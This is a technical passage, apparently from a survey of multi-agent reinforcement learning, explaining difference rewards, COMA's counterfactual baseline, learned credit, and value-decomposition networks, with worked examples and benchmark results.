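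Agents on the plain team reward also reached the optimum, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents on the difference reward. In a variant where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long. As expected from the proof, the two rewards favour the same behaviour, and the difference reward makes it easier to find. Agents on the difference reward also needed less information, since each had to know only the attendance on the night it went.

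Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, found a similar gap in bin packing, where each agent chose the bin for one item and the aim was to use as few bins as possible. With 20 items and 200 steps of learning, agents used 3.3 bins on average with a difference reward and 7.8 with the team reward. The difference reward brought 72% of runs within one bin of the best result, while no runs with the team reward came that close.

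In both problems, the researchers had a formula for the team reward and could compute the missing term exactly. The formula also depended only on the current choices, so no agent could change what its teammates could do later.

### When actions have later consequences

Most tasks run for many steps, and the obvious extension is to compute a difference reward at each step and add them up. At step $t$, the subtracted term is $r(s_t, c_i, a_{-i})$, the team's reward in state $s_t$ if agent $i$ had taken the default action. The agent's current action cannot change that term, but its earlier actions helped bring about $s_t$. An agent can therefore increase its difference rewards either by making the team do better or by bringing about states in which the team would do worse if the agent took the default action.

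An invented example shows what can go wrong. At step 1, an agent either teaches its teammate a skill or withholds it, and the team earns nothing yet. At step 2, if the teammate has learned the skill, the team earns 10 whether or not the agent acts. Otherwise, the team earns 9 if the agent acts and 0 if it doesn't. The default action at step 2 is to do nothing.

| | Teach | Withhold, then act |
|---|---|---|
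| Team reward over the episode | 10 | 9 |
| Step-by-step difference rewards | 0 + (10 − 10) = 0 | 0 + (9 − 0) = 9 |
| Difference reward over the whole episode | 10 − 0 = 10 | 9 − 0 = 9 |

When the difference reward is computed separately at each step, the agent gets nothing for teaching, because the team no longer needs it by step 2. It gets 9 for withholding the skill and then doing the work itself. Training would therefore push it to make itself indispensable, which would lower the team's reward by 1. More samples would only make it learn this faster, because the objective has changed.

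Li, Xie and Lu (2022) describe the general problem, though not this case, in *Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. They warn that using difference rewards directly may bias the agents severely away from the original objective.

One remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to replace the agent throughout the episode. With a replacement that withheld the skill at step 1 and did nothing at step 2, the team would have earned 0, and subtracting 0 from both outcomes leaves teaching ahead. Another fixed course of action would also work. If the replacement taught the teammate, the difference reward would be 0 for teaching and −1 for withholding. The single-round proof applies again, with whole courses of action in place of single actions, because the real agent's actions can't affect an episode in which it has been replaced from the start.

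This means running the episode again and letting the teammates respond to the change, which may take little compute when the interaction is short. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses a pair in which a Thinker passes its output to a Solver. To credit the Thinker, the method runs the Solver again on the question alone and subtracts the reward from that run from the original reward. The Thinker could gain nothing by making the Solver dependent on it within one episode, because the Solver doesn't receive the Thinker's output in the second run.

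*COSAC* (2026) deals with longer chains of agents that act in order, each seeing the earlier moves. It uses counterfactual continuations, so an agent's credit includes how its action changes what later agents do. In a simulated task with four actions per agent, COSAC's errors in estimating credit stayed nearly flat as the team grew, as long as the agents' contributions simply added up, while the errors of two rival methods grew. COSAC had the lowest average error in teams of four or more, but a rival did best in teams of two.

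### Clamping everything the agent affects

In 1999, Wolpert and colleagues proposed a solution to the problem of time that does not require running the episode again. They define an agent's *effect set* as every part of the system's history that would change if the agent's starting state changed. This includes the agent's own later actions and the later states of any teammate it influences. To compute the agent's reward, the designer sets everything in the effect set to a fixed value in the recorded history, works out the team reward for this altered history, and subtracts it from the actual team reward.

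The altered history does not have to be possible. It can include a teammate performing a skill nobody taught it, because the history is only used to compute a number that the agent cannot influence. Everything the agent could influence is set to a fixed value, so the proof still holds and the reward is factored over the whole history. The designer needs to know the team's reward function and which parts of the history the agent affects, but does not need a model of how the system would have developed.

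In the teaching example, the effect set includes whether the teammate has the skill. Setting that to "untrained" and the agent's step-2 action to "do nothing" gives an altered history worth 0, so the agent gets 10 for teaching and 9 for withholding. If the designer mistakenly clamped only the agent's own actions and left the teammate's training as recorded, the agent would again get 0 for teaching and 9 for withholding, and it would learn to withhold.

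Clamping more of the history also removes less noise, because a teammate's behaviour cancels only if it appears unchanged in both terms, and clamped behaviour doesn't. If an agent influences everything that happens after its first move, the subtracted term is a constant and the agent in effect learns from the plain team reward. Wolpert and colleagues' theorem on learnability likewise predicts a large gain when the clamped part is a small share of the system.

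The bar problem was favourable in this respect because an agent there affects others only by slightly changing their rewards. The researchers therefore clamped only the agent's own choices of night, and estimated that this made its reward about 11 times as learnable as the team reward. In a team whose members teach, block or supply one another, effect sets would be much larger, so clamping them would improve learnability much less.

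### Learned reward models and Dr.Reinforce

Every version of the idea requires the reward the team would have received if something else had happened. This is easy to get when the whole task is one step. In *Fast Sequence Generation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agents choose the words of a sentence in a single step, so the training program can swap in another word and score the new sentence. In longer tasks, the designer needs either the formula for the reward or a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try a different action. Without either, the designer has to have the reward function learned from experience.

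Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, tried both a known and a learned reward function. Their algorithm Dr.Reinforce uses REINFORCE but replaces the team's return with a discounted sum of aristocrat utilities, one for each step, with the average in each taken over the agent's current policy. A variant, Dr.ReinforceR, trains a neural network to predict the team reward from the state and everyone's actions, and uses its predictions to estimate that average. They argue that this is easier than learning a critic, because the reward for a given state and joint action stays the same, while the total future reward a critic has to predict keeps changing as the agents learn.

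They tested both versions on a 10 × 10 grid with ten runs per condition. In one task, rovers spread out to cover a set of landmarks. In the other, predators earned a team reward whenever at least one of them was within one cell of a randomly moving prey. With three rovers, the learned version matched the one that knew the true rewards. In larger teams it did worse than that version but still beat COMA and the other methods they tried. In the predator task, it stayed close to the version with true rewards throughout. With five and eight predators, COMA did worse than plain REINFORCE trained on the team reward. The researchers had chosen all the learning rates with three agents, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage in larger teams.

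The reward network was weakest at predicting rewards for combinations of actions the agents rarely took. These errors grew with team size in the rover task, where the learned version also fell behind. Difference rewards depend on such predictions because they compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Difference rewards policy gradients*, also offer a proof that Dr.Reinforce follows the same average gradient as the plain team reward. This conflicts with the warning from Li and colleagues, and the proof has a gap. It treats the whole sum of subtracted terms as a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's current action. That is true of the term for the current step, but the terms for later steps depend on later states, which the current action helps determine. The proof writes out the probabilities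 of those later states in full, but then moves them outside the sum over the agent's current action, as if that action had no influence on them.

At any later step, the aristocrat utility subtracts exactly what the agent's policy earns on average in that state. The agent's later difference rewards therefore average zero, whatever state its earlier actions led to. On average, only the immediate reward trains each action, as it would with a discount factor of 0. In the teaching example, teaching and withholding both average 0, so the agent has no incentive to make itself indispensable, but it has no incentive to teach either.

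This is consistent with the good results on the grid. The rovers' reward changes with every step towards a landmark, and a predator near the prey only has to stay near it. An agent that learns which move brings the most reward immediately can do well in both tasks, so they are poor tests of whether an agent learns to make moves that only help later.

Li and colleagues propose a way to keep the team's objective. At each step they subtract the average reward over the agent's possible actions, as in the aristocrat utility, but they also add the discounted average for the next step:

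$$\tilde r_{i,t} = r_t + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a_i}[r_{t+1}] - \mathbb{E}_{a_i}[r_t]$$

Over an episode, the amount added at each step is subtracted at the next, so only the subtraction at the current step remains, and the agent's current action cannot affect it. In the example, teaching now yields 10 at step 1 and withholding yields 9, provided the agent always acts at step 2 when its teammate is untrained.

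But this removes teammates' noise only from the immediate reward, so Li and colleagues add a parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1 that extends the subtraction to later steps. At $\beta = 0$ the agent learns from the ordinary team return, and at $\beta = 1$ from the same sum of differences as Dr.Reinforce. In between, a reward that arrives $l$ steps after an action keeps, on average, a share $1 - \beta^{l+1}$ of its influence on that action. With $\beta = 0.9$, the advantage of teaching over withholding shrinks from 1 to 0.19. Oddly, this weakens consequences one step away much more than those ten steps away, which keep about 69% of their influence.

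The experiments fit this account. In a 16-step game where the payoff at each step depends only on that step's actions, higher values of $\beta$ worked better, as expected when actions have no later effects that could be lost. In other experiments, extending the subtraction over too many steps could hurt performance significantly.

### Choosing the default

In a single round, the default cannot change which action is best, but it can greatly affect how quickly agents find it. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari compared two defaults in a task where each of 100 agents chose three out of four music formats. The team reward depended on the agents' tastes, how many others chose each format, and whether neighbours agreed. The first default was "no formats", and the researchers liken the resulting difference reward to the Groves mechanism, the family of payment schemes that includes Clarke's. The second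 default was "all four formats". They report that it outperformed the first by more than two orders of magnitude.

This is probably because an agent with three formats is one away from having all four but three away from having none, and more of the teammates' influence cancels when the imagined situation is closer to the real one. If so, absence is often a poor default, even though it matches how people usually think about someone's contribution.

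The aristocrat utility averages over the agent's possible actions, so there is no need to pick a default action. Tumer and Wolpert compared it with a fixed default on a problem where the team had to choose a set of imperfect measuring devices whose errors cancelled out. Each agent decided whether to include one device. In results averaged over 1,000 runs of 200 steps each, agents trained on the aristocrat utility did best. With 1,000 devices, their remaining error was up to 20 times smaller than that of a simple search. Agents trained with a fixed default improved no faster than random choice as devices were added.

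An exact average is impossible when an agent has infinitely many actions, such as every angle of a steering wheel. *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, 2026) instead draws a default action at random from the agent's stored experience at each update, and uses a critic to estimate what the team would have earned with it. As the agent's behaviour settles, the default comes to resemble what the agent normally does. This keeps the comparison close to situations on which the critic has had more training.

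Huang tested the method on simulated cars that drive close together and have to avoid oncoming vehicles. With two cars, the collision rate was 2.9%, compared with 4.8% for the best competing method. With three it was 6.7% compared with 75.9%, and with seven it was 9.1% compared with 29.3%. But the competing methods built for discrete actions could only choose among five coarse commands, such as changing lane or slowing down, and the task required fine steering.

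In a further test with three cars, every version could steer freely. The sampled default did better than a fixed default of steering straight ahead, and better than the average of 32 past actions. This comparison is more relevant, but its result is hard to explain. Huang uses a deterministic policy gradient, which adjusts each action by following the slope of the critic's estimate. A subtracted term that doesn't depend on the agent's own action has no slope in that direction, so in principle the choice of default should make no difference. The subtraction might have affected training through the single network that the cars share. The result could also be chance, since Huang trained each version only three times.

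## Counterfactual baselines: the team's objective with less noise

Computing a difference reward requires finding out what the team would have earned if one agent had acted differently. Foerster and colleagues wanted to train teams of units in the video game StarCraft, which cannot be rewound to try another action. Their 2017 algorithm, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), gets the comparison from a critic instead. COMA uses the comparison as a baseline, so every agent still trains on the whole team reward and only the noise in its learning signal changes.

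### How COMA works

COMA trains one critic for the whole team. The critic takes the state and every agent's action and outputs $Q(s, a)$, an estimate of the discounted team reward from that moment on. Each agent still acts only on its own observations, written $o_i$.

To judge agent $i$'s action, the training program takes the critic's estimate for what the agents actually did. It then subtracts the average estimate over everything agent $i$ could have done, weighted by how likely its policy $\pi_i$ was to do it:

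$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{c} \pi_i(c \mid o_i)\, Q(s, c, a_{-i})$$

The teammates' actions, $a_{-i}$, are the same in both terms. In the game of gathering and helping, suppose both agents choose at random, agent 2 gathers, and the critic has learned the game perfectly. Its estimates for agent 1 are 6 for gathering and 9 for helping. The baseline is 7.5, so helping scores +1.5 and gathering −1.5.

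A critic with a separate output for every joint action would be far too large, since five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. COMA's critic instead takes the teammates' actions as inputs and has ten outputs, one for each action of the agent being evaluated. A single pass through the network gives all the values used in the formula for that agent. The input grows only in proportion to the size of the team.

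Training repeats three steps. The agents play some episodes with their current policies. The program then adjusts the critic towards the returns that followed, which it calculates from actual rewards and the critic's own estimates of what comes later. Finally, it computes an advantage for every agent at every step and updates the policies. The critic's update corrects only the output for the action the agent took, so the other nine outputs depend on what the network has learned from similar situations.

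### Why the objective stays the same

The baseline depends on the state, the teammates' actions and agent $i$'s policy, but not on which action agent $i$ happened to take. Call it $b$. Averaged over agent $i$'s possible actions, its contribution to the gradient is

$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\, b = b \sum_{a_i} \nabla_\theta\, \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

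The first step holds because a probability times the slope of its logarithm is the slope of the probability. The second holds because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their slopes sum to 0. In the example, the nudge is +½ for gathering and −½ for helping, and each action is taken half the time, so the average is still zero after both nudges are multiplied by 7.5.

This holds for every state and every combination of teammates' actions, so it holds on average over all of them. Only the gradient for $Q$ remains. Foerster and colleagues show that this gradient, summed over the agents, is the ordinary policy gradient that a single learner controlling the whole team would follow. An agent trained with COMA therefore has the same agent boundary as one trained on the plain team reward, and the same reason to help a gatherer at a loss to itself.

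"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" also proves that COMA converges to a local optimum, under assumptions about how fast the critic learns and what form it takes. A deep network doesn't usually have the required form, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the paper's experiments. A local optimum can also be poor, as in the climbing game.

Unlike the step-by-step difference rewards in Dr.Reinforce, COMA also keeps later consequences in the objective. Its critic estimates the whole future return, so in the earlier teaching example it gives 10 for teaching the teammate and 9 for withholding the skill. If the agent chooses between them with equal probability, the baseline is 9.5, and the agent gets +0.5 for teaching and −0.5 for withholding.

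The proof requires the teammates only to choose without knowing agent $i$'s action at that step. If a teammate saw the action first and responded to it, the baseline would depend on that action through the teammate's response, and the baseline's contribution would no longer average to zero.

Unlike a baseline, a counterfactual comparison added to the reward becomes part of the return, so it can change which behaviour is best. For example, in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) give agents extra reward for changing the state, compared with what their usual behaviour would produce, in ways that are likely to affect how the opponents respond. They report better results against opponents whose strategies the team had not met in training.

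### The self-consistency problem

When an episode lasts one step, COMA's advantage equals the aristocrat utility with its average taken over the agent's current policy. If an agent learns the value of each action from that utility, as in Q-learning, the reward for an action depends on the policy, and the policy depends on the learned values, so the rewards and the values keep changing each other. Foerster and colleagues call this a self-consistency problem and say it is why earlier work mostly used fixed defaults.

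For example, suppose agent 1 has a third option, resting, which leaves the team with nothing, and its teammate always gathers. At first agent 1 nearly always rests, so the average subtracted from its reward is close to 0. Gathering scores about 6 and helping about 9, and the agent stores both scores. As it comes to help almost every time, the average rises towards 9 and the score for helping falls towards 0. If the agent has not tried gathering again, its stored score for gathering is still 6, so it switches to gathering, even though helping is better for the team.

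COMA avoids this because it computes each advantage from the critic and the current policy, uses it for one update and discards it. The critic learns the plain team return. The baseline changes as the policy changes, but its average contribution to the gradient is zero for any policy.

### How much noise the baseline removes

In the two-agent game, subtracting a counterfactual average barely reduces the noise. It helps much more when a teammate's contribution does not depend on agent 1. Suppose a third agent flips a coin and adds 0 or 10 to the team reward. The average team reward is now 12, which serves as the ordinary state-value baseline. We again assume that the critic is exact.

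| Agent 1, agent 2 | Team reward (coin adds 0 or 10) | Minus state value | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| gathers, gathers | 6 or 16 | −6 or +4 | −1.5 |
| helps, gathers | 9 or 19 | −3 or +7 | +1.5 |
| gathers, helps | 9 or 19 | −3 or +7 | +2.5 |
| helps, helps | 4 or 14 | −8 or +2 | −2.5 |
| **Mean square** | | **29.5** | **4.25** |

With the state-value baseline, the sign of the signal depends mostly on the coin. COMA's baseline cancels the coin's effect, because the coin adds the same amount to both terms. The expected gradient is 0.25 towards gathering with either baseline, because agent 2 helps half the time and gathering is then much better. COMA's baseline reduces the variance of the gradient samples from 7.31 to 1.00.

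No baseline can reduce the variance below 1.00. In *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) divide the variance into three parts, from the state, the teammates' actions and the agent's own action. A baseline can reduce only the third. COMA has already removed all of that part in the example, where every sample is −0.75 when agent 2 gathers and +1.25 when agent 2 helps, whatever agent 1 does.

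Kuba and colleagues also worked out how the noise grows with the team. They start from a critic that knows only agent $i$'s own action and averages over everyone else's. Replacing it with a critic of the joint action, with no baseline, adds variance of at most

$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $B_i$ is the largest possible size of agent $i$'s nudge, and $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage, positive or negative, that any agent's action can have. With COMA's baseline the limit is

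$$\frac{(\epsilon_i B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the largest advantage of agent $i$'s own actions. The number of agents has dropped out. The limit can still be high if, for instance, one agent is able to undo its teammates' mistakes with a single action.

Both results assume exact critics. With an exact critic of its own action alone, agent 1 in the example would get +0.5 for gathering and −0.5 for helping every time. Such a critic is hard to learn because its training data reflect the teammates' actions too, and its estimates go out of date whenever the teammates change their behaviour.

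#### A better baseline than COMA's

COMA weights each action by its probability. Kuba and colleagues show that the baseline with the least variance also weights each action by the squared size of its nudge:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi_i \rVert^2\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi_i \rVert^2\,\big]}$$

where both averages are over agent $i$'s own actions. When an agent already takes an action 80% of the time, taking it once more changes the policy very little, so the baseline doesn't need to be close to that action's value. Rare actions cause large changes, and the baseline should be closer to theirs.

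In the paper's numerical example, an agent takes three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the actions are worth 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7 and the best baseline is about 43.7. The variance is 1,015 with COMA's baseline and 673 with the best one. In the gathering game, the two baselines are the same when agent 1 chooses at random, because both nudges are the same size.

Computing the sizes of the nudges for a whole network takes a lot of computation, so the researchers use only its last layer. They added this version of the baseline to COMA and to a multi-agent form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move a policy. With PPO, the variability of the gradient's size fell by about two thirds on one StarCraft map but by less than a tenth on a simulated running robot with six agents. They report better performance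 on both kinds of task.

### The StarCraft results

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles between two identical teams. One program controlled each unit on the learning side, and the game's hand-written rules controlled the enemy. Units could see only as far as they could shoot. They all received the same reward, which was the damage the team inflicted minus half the damage it took, plus bonuses for kills and for winning.

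The comparison with central-QV isolates the effect of the baseline, because central-QV also has a critic of the joint action but subtracts a separately learned state value. The table gives the average percentage of battles won at the end of training over 35 runs, with 95% confidence intervals. It also gives the result for a simple hand-written strategy.

| Battle | COMA | Central-QV | Hand-written strategy |
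|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87 ± 3 | 83 ± 5 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 81 ± 5 | 71 ± 9 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 ± 3 | 76 ± 1 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47 ± 5 | 39 ± 5 | 63 |

COMA won more often on all four maps. The intervals overlap on every map except the one with wraiths, although overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. If the runs are independent, the 8-point gap with dragoons and zealots is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but the gaps on the two marine maps are not. Foerster and colleagues call the results "a strong indicator that our counterfactual baseline is crucial", but gaps of 4 to 10 points don't support a claim that strong.

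Part of the gap may also come from errors in the networks. COMA's two terms come from the same network, so an error that affects all of an agent's actions equally cancels out. Central-QV takes its terms from two networks with separate errors. The experiment dates from 2017, and COMA has done less well in later benchmarks.

### When the critic is wrong

COMA replaces the noise of sampled returns with a critic's estimates, which can be wrong. The advantage is a small difference between large numbers. Suppose returns vary from one moment to another with a standard deviation of 10, mostly because of luck, and one agent's choice changes the return by 0.1. A critic whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 would explain 91% of the variation in returns, but its errors would be 30 times as large as the agent's effect. Any part of those errors that differs between the agent's actions becomes false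 credit.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) checked how often this happens in a simulator that can return to any moment of a fire. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a fire that spreads at random, and each has 20 possible actions. To measure each action's value, Moghaddasi replayed the rest of the episode 16 times per action, using the same random events for every action, and compared the results with the credit from a COMA-style critic.

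The four critics tested this way explained 91–95% of the variation in team returns, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large. At earlier moments in the fire, with 64 replays per action to reduce noise, the credit was 20 to 42 times too large. In 19 to 47 of each critic's 64 test cases, all 20 actions led to the same return in every replay, but the critic still rated some above others. The critics also ranked the actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft, both before and after training.

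Credit that is too large by a constant factor would do no harm, because the learning algorithm rescales it. Whether the critics rank the actions correctly matters more. Moghaddasi could not determine whether they do, because even 256 replays per action left too much noise.

Agents trained on the learned credit ended with a burn score of 27.0%, compared with 26.6% for agents trained on the plain team reward. The score measures how long each part of the map burned, so lower is better. Half of the learned-credit runs had stopped learning because of a numerical limit on the policies, but removing the limit did not help. Training on a difference reward that Moghaddasi computed by replaying single steps lowered the score to 20.9%. Step-by-step difference rewards can distort the objective, and here they could in principle reward a crew for letting a fire grow before fighting it. Even so, this accurate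 credit for a slightly different objective worked better than the learned credit, which had the right objective but was inaccurate. These results come from one simulator and use COMA's credit inside a PPO-based algorithm, so the size of the errors may well differ elsewhere.

With a simulator, a designer can compute COMA's baseline exactly without a critic, but this takes many reward evaluations. *Look Back* (2026) did this in a one-step task and needed 1 + 20$K$ evaluations per episode for $K$ agents, compared with 1 + $K$ for difference rewards. With 60 agents, that is 1,201 evaluations instead of 61. The paper's own method needs 1 + 3$K$, and it beat COMA at every team size when all methods used the same number of evaluations.

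#### As policies become deterministic

COMA's signal shrinks as an agent's policy becomes more deterministic. If agent 1 helps 99% of the time and its teammate gathers, the baseline is 8.97 and helping scores only +0.03. Foerster and colleagues consider this a benefit and credit it with making training more stable than it was with a critic that estimates only state values.

It is less welcome when the agent has settled on the wrong action. An agent that gathers 99% of the time gets −0.03 for gathering and +2.97 for helping, but it tries helping only once in a hundred steps. The expected policy gradient shrinks as a policy becomes deterministic, whatever the baseline. COMA's critic also gets little data on the rare action, so its estimate of helping's value may be far from the true 9. Foerster and colleagues gave every action a minimum probability, which they lowered over the first 750 training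 episodes but never set to zero.

#### When an agent leaves early

Part of a team's reward can arrive after an agent has gone. For example, a unit might die holding off the enemy, which allows its teammates to win. The unit should learn that this was worth doing, even though it was gone when the reward came. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the posthumous credit assignment problem.

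The usual solution is to leave a dead agent in the data as a placeholder that does nothing until the episode ends. The critic then has to learn to ignore the placeholders, and Cohen and colleagues show that this slows learning even when the task is just to average up to ten numbers. Their version of COMA, MA-POCA, uses an attention mechanism that accepts any number of inputs, so the critic receives only the agents that are still active. The critic's estimate at the moment of the sacrifice still includes the rewards the survivors go on to earn, so the dead agent gets credit for them. Cohen and colleagues report large gains over other methods in tasks where agents appear or die partway through.

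### Removing one language-model agent

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (March 2026) applies the same idea to language models without using a critic. A Thinker and a Solver work on mathematics questions, and the Thinker's baseline is the reward the Solver earns when it answers again without the Thinker's text.

The paper proves that this subtraction doesn't change the Thinker's expected gradient if, for a given question and Solver, the subtracted reward is independent of what the Thinker wrote in the original run. This condition holds here because the Solver's second answer starts from the question alone. Given the condition, the proof is the same as COMA's.

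It would fail if anything the Thinker had influenced were left in the comparison. Suppose the Thinker writes a plan, the Solver asks about it, and the Thinker replies. If the designer deleted only the reply, the plan and the Solver's question would remain. The Thinker could earn more credit by writing a plan that was useless without the reply, which would make the reply look valuable without improving the team's answer. The same condition applies to the running averages that the method uses to scale the credit.

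The proof doesn't cover the Solver, since without it there would be no answer to score. The Solver learns from a blend of two scores, one for the pair's answer and one for the answer it gave alone. The pair's score gets more weight when the Thinker has recently been useful. This is meant to keep the Solver able to work alone, but its training signal is no longer just the team's reward minus a baseline.

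The subtraction is also unlikely to reduce noise for the Thinker. The paper proves that it does if the Solver's unaided reward is closer to the ideal baseline than zero is. But GRPO, the optimiser in the main experiments, already samples four attempts at each question and subtracts their average reward. For any one question, the Solver's unaided answer is independent of the Thinker's text, so subtracting its reward only adds noise. If the pair solves a question 60% of the time and the Solver alone solves it 50% of the time, the variance of the reward rises from 0.24 to 0.49. Averaging the rewards of many unaided answers would remove the extra noise, but all four attempts would then have the same baseline, which GRPO's own subtraction would cancel.

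The measured gains are small and uneven. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems similar to those in training, counterfactual credit with GRPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than a shared reward for all four base models. Each result comes from a single training run, and a score near 75% has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of 500 problems alone. Across four other benchmarks, counterfactual credit did better in 9 of 14 comparisons. The largest changes were on AMC23, a set of competition problems, where one model rose from 20% to 35% and another fell from 57.5% to 45%.

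With a different optimiser, GSPO, counterfactual credit raised one model's MATH500 score from 57.8% to 59.2%, but lowered another's from 87.0% to 84.4% and a mixed pair's from 87.2% to 87.0%. The method also used more computation than the shared reward because the Solver generated extra answers. If it does help, the reason may be the Solver's altered signal or the scaling's effect on each question's weight, but the experiments did not test either separately.

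## Learning to divide the team's value among agents

COMA evaluates every agent with a single critic of the whole team's actions. Value decomposition splits that critic into one value function per agent. Each agent takes the action that has the highest value under its own function, so it needs no separate policy. The designer also doesn't have to work out what reward the team would have received if one agent had acted differently.

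### Value-decomposition networks

The simplest version is the value-decomposition network (VDN) of Sunehag and colleagues, which adds the agents' values together:

$$Q_{tot}(h, a) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is everything agent $i$ has observed and done so far. Training is ordinary Q-learning on the total, $Q_{tot}$. It adjusts the networks to reduce the squared difference between $Q_{tot}$ and a target, which is the current team reward plus the discounted maximum of $Q_{tot}$ at the next step.

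Because the total is a plain sum, every agent's network receives the same error. The agents' values come to differ because each agent sees different things. Suppose one warehouse robot is about to deliver a parcel while its teammate, out of sight, drives down an empty aisle. If the total is too low, training raises both robots' values. But the teammate often drives down that aisle when no delivery follows, and those samples push its value back down. A reward nearly always follows what the delivering robot sees, so its value stays high.

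Training the agents' value functions as a sum removes some of the noise that teammates cause. In the earlier example, a third agent flips a coin and adds 0 or 10 to the team reward. An agent that predicts the team reward from its own action alone cannot account for the coin. With a sum, the third agent's value function can learn the difference of 10 between its two outcomes, so the coin no longer adds to the error that trains the other two agents.

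An agent still gets credit for helping a teammate, because the target also includes the teammate's future value. In the example of teaching or withholding a skill, the best total at step 2 is 10 after teaching and 9 after withholding. The first agent therefore learns to teach, as long as the agents can observe whether the teammate has the skill.

#### What the parts mean

Sunehag and colleagues do not require each agent's part to be a value function for any particular reward. Only the sum of the parts has to estimate the team's value. If training added 100 to all of agent 1's values and subtracted 100 from all of agent 2's, the total would stay the same, and so would both agents' choices, because each agent only compares the values of its own actions. A high value for agent 1 is therefore no evidence that agent 1 contributed much.

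In VDN, the designer chooses the team reward and training determines which part of it each agent responds to, so an agent has no fixed weights on its teammates' rewards. The division can shift during training as the agents' behaviour changes. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2023) describes VDN as assigning credit according to how well an agent's state and action predict the team's return, which is not quite the same as how much of that return the agent caused. In DTE's own method, only one of several sub-policies acts in each episode. That one deserves the credit, so DTE trains it on the real rewards and the others on zero, and the division does not have to be learned.

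### The maze experiments

Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on pairs of agents in small mazes. Each agent could see only two squares to either side and four ahead. There were three kinds of task:

- In Fetch, the team scored 3 points when a player picked up an object and 5 when it brought the object back.
- In Switch, the players started at opposite ends of a map and scored a point each for reaching the other end, but two players couldn't pass each other in a corridor.
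- In Checkers, one player earned the team 10 points per apple and lost it 10 per lemon. The other earned or lost only 1, so it did best to clear the lemons and leave the apples.

Fetch and Switch had three maps each, bringing the total to seven tasks. The researchers ran every design ten times on each task, for 50,000 episodes per run. They compared VDN with independent learners, each trained on the whole team reward, and with a central learner that chose both players' actions together. Each player had eight actions, so the central learner had 64 joint actions to evaluate.

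Averaged over the tasks, every version of VDN did much better than the independent learners and the central learner. A central learner that used value decomposition internally did better than those two baselines but worse than VDN. In Fetch, the learned values also made sense to a human observer. Each player's value rose shortly before that player picked something up or dropped it off, even though the environment gave only a team reward that didn't identify who had earned it.

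Dividing the value with VDN did not always prevent a lazy agent. On the Fetch map with one corridor, one player still became lazy when the players had separate networks. Giving them a shared network and identity labels solved that task completely. But sharing a network caused trouble in Checkers, where one player's rewards were ten times the other's. All these tasks had two players, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with larger teams.

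### Where a sum goes wrong

A sum assumes that the value of one agent's action doesn't depend on what the others are doing, which isn't true in the game of gathering and helping. The table shows the additive fit with the least squared error when all four joint actions appear equally often in the training data.

| Joint action | Team reward | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both gather | 6 | 8 |
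| Only agent 1 helps | 9 | 7 |
| Only agent 2 helps | 9 | 7 |
| Both help | 4 | 6 |

Splitting this equally gives each agent a value of 4 for gathering and 3 for helping, so both agents gather and the team gets 6 instead of 9. More data of the same kind would not change the result.

A different mix of data would. If the agents choose independently and agent 2 gathers with probability $p$, agent 1's value for gathering exceeds its value for helping by

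$$p(6-9) + (1-p)(9-4) = 5 - 8p$$

Agent 1 therefore gathers if its teammate has been gathering less than five eighths of the time and helps otherwise. Because credit depends on what the teammate has been doing, the same action in the same game can earn credit at one point in training and lose it at another.

Suppose the agents have settled on one gatherer and one helper, and each acts at random a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. The gatherer's gap is $5 - 4\varepsilon$ in favour of gathering, and the helper's is $3 - 4\varepsilon$ in favour of helping, so both agents keep their roles as long as $\varepsilon$ is below ¾. But if both start out gathering and explore little, each agent's fit gives helping the higher value. Once both switch to helping, the new fits give gathering the higher value. Refitting from scratch each time would therefore make the pair alternate between rewards of 6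 and 4. Gradual updates and chance differences between the agents can end this alternation.

Like COMA, VDN aims to maximise the team reward, but the functions it can learn may not include the team's true value function. Even with unlimited data, it can therefore favour behaviour that doesn't maximise the team reward. COMA's baseline doesn't introduce this bias, because it leaves the average gradient unchanged.

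When all joint actions appear equally often, VDN does not ease the coordination problem in Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, although Sunehag and colleagues expected it to, because the agents learn together. The additive fit favours a2 and b2, the pair worth 5, for the same reason that independent learners do.

### QMIX and monotonic mixing

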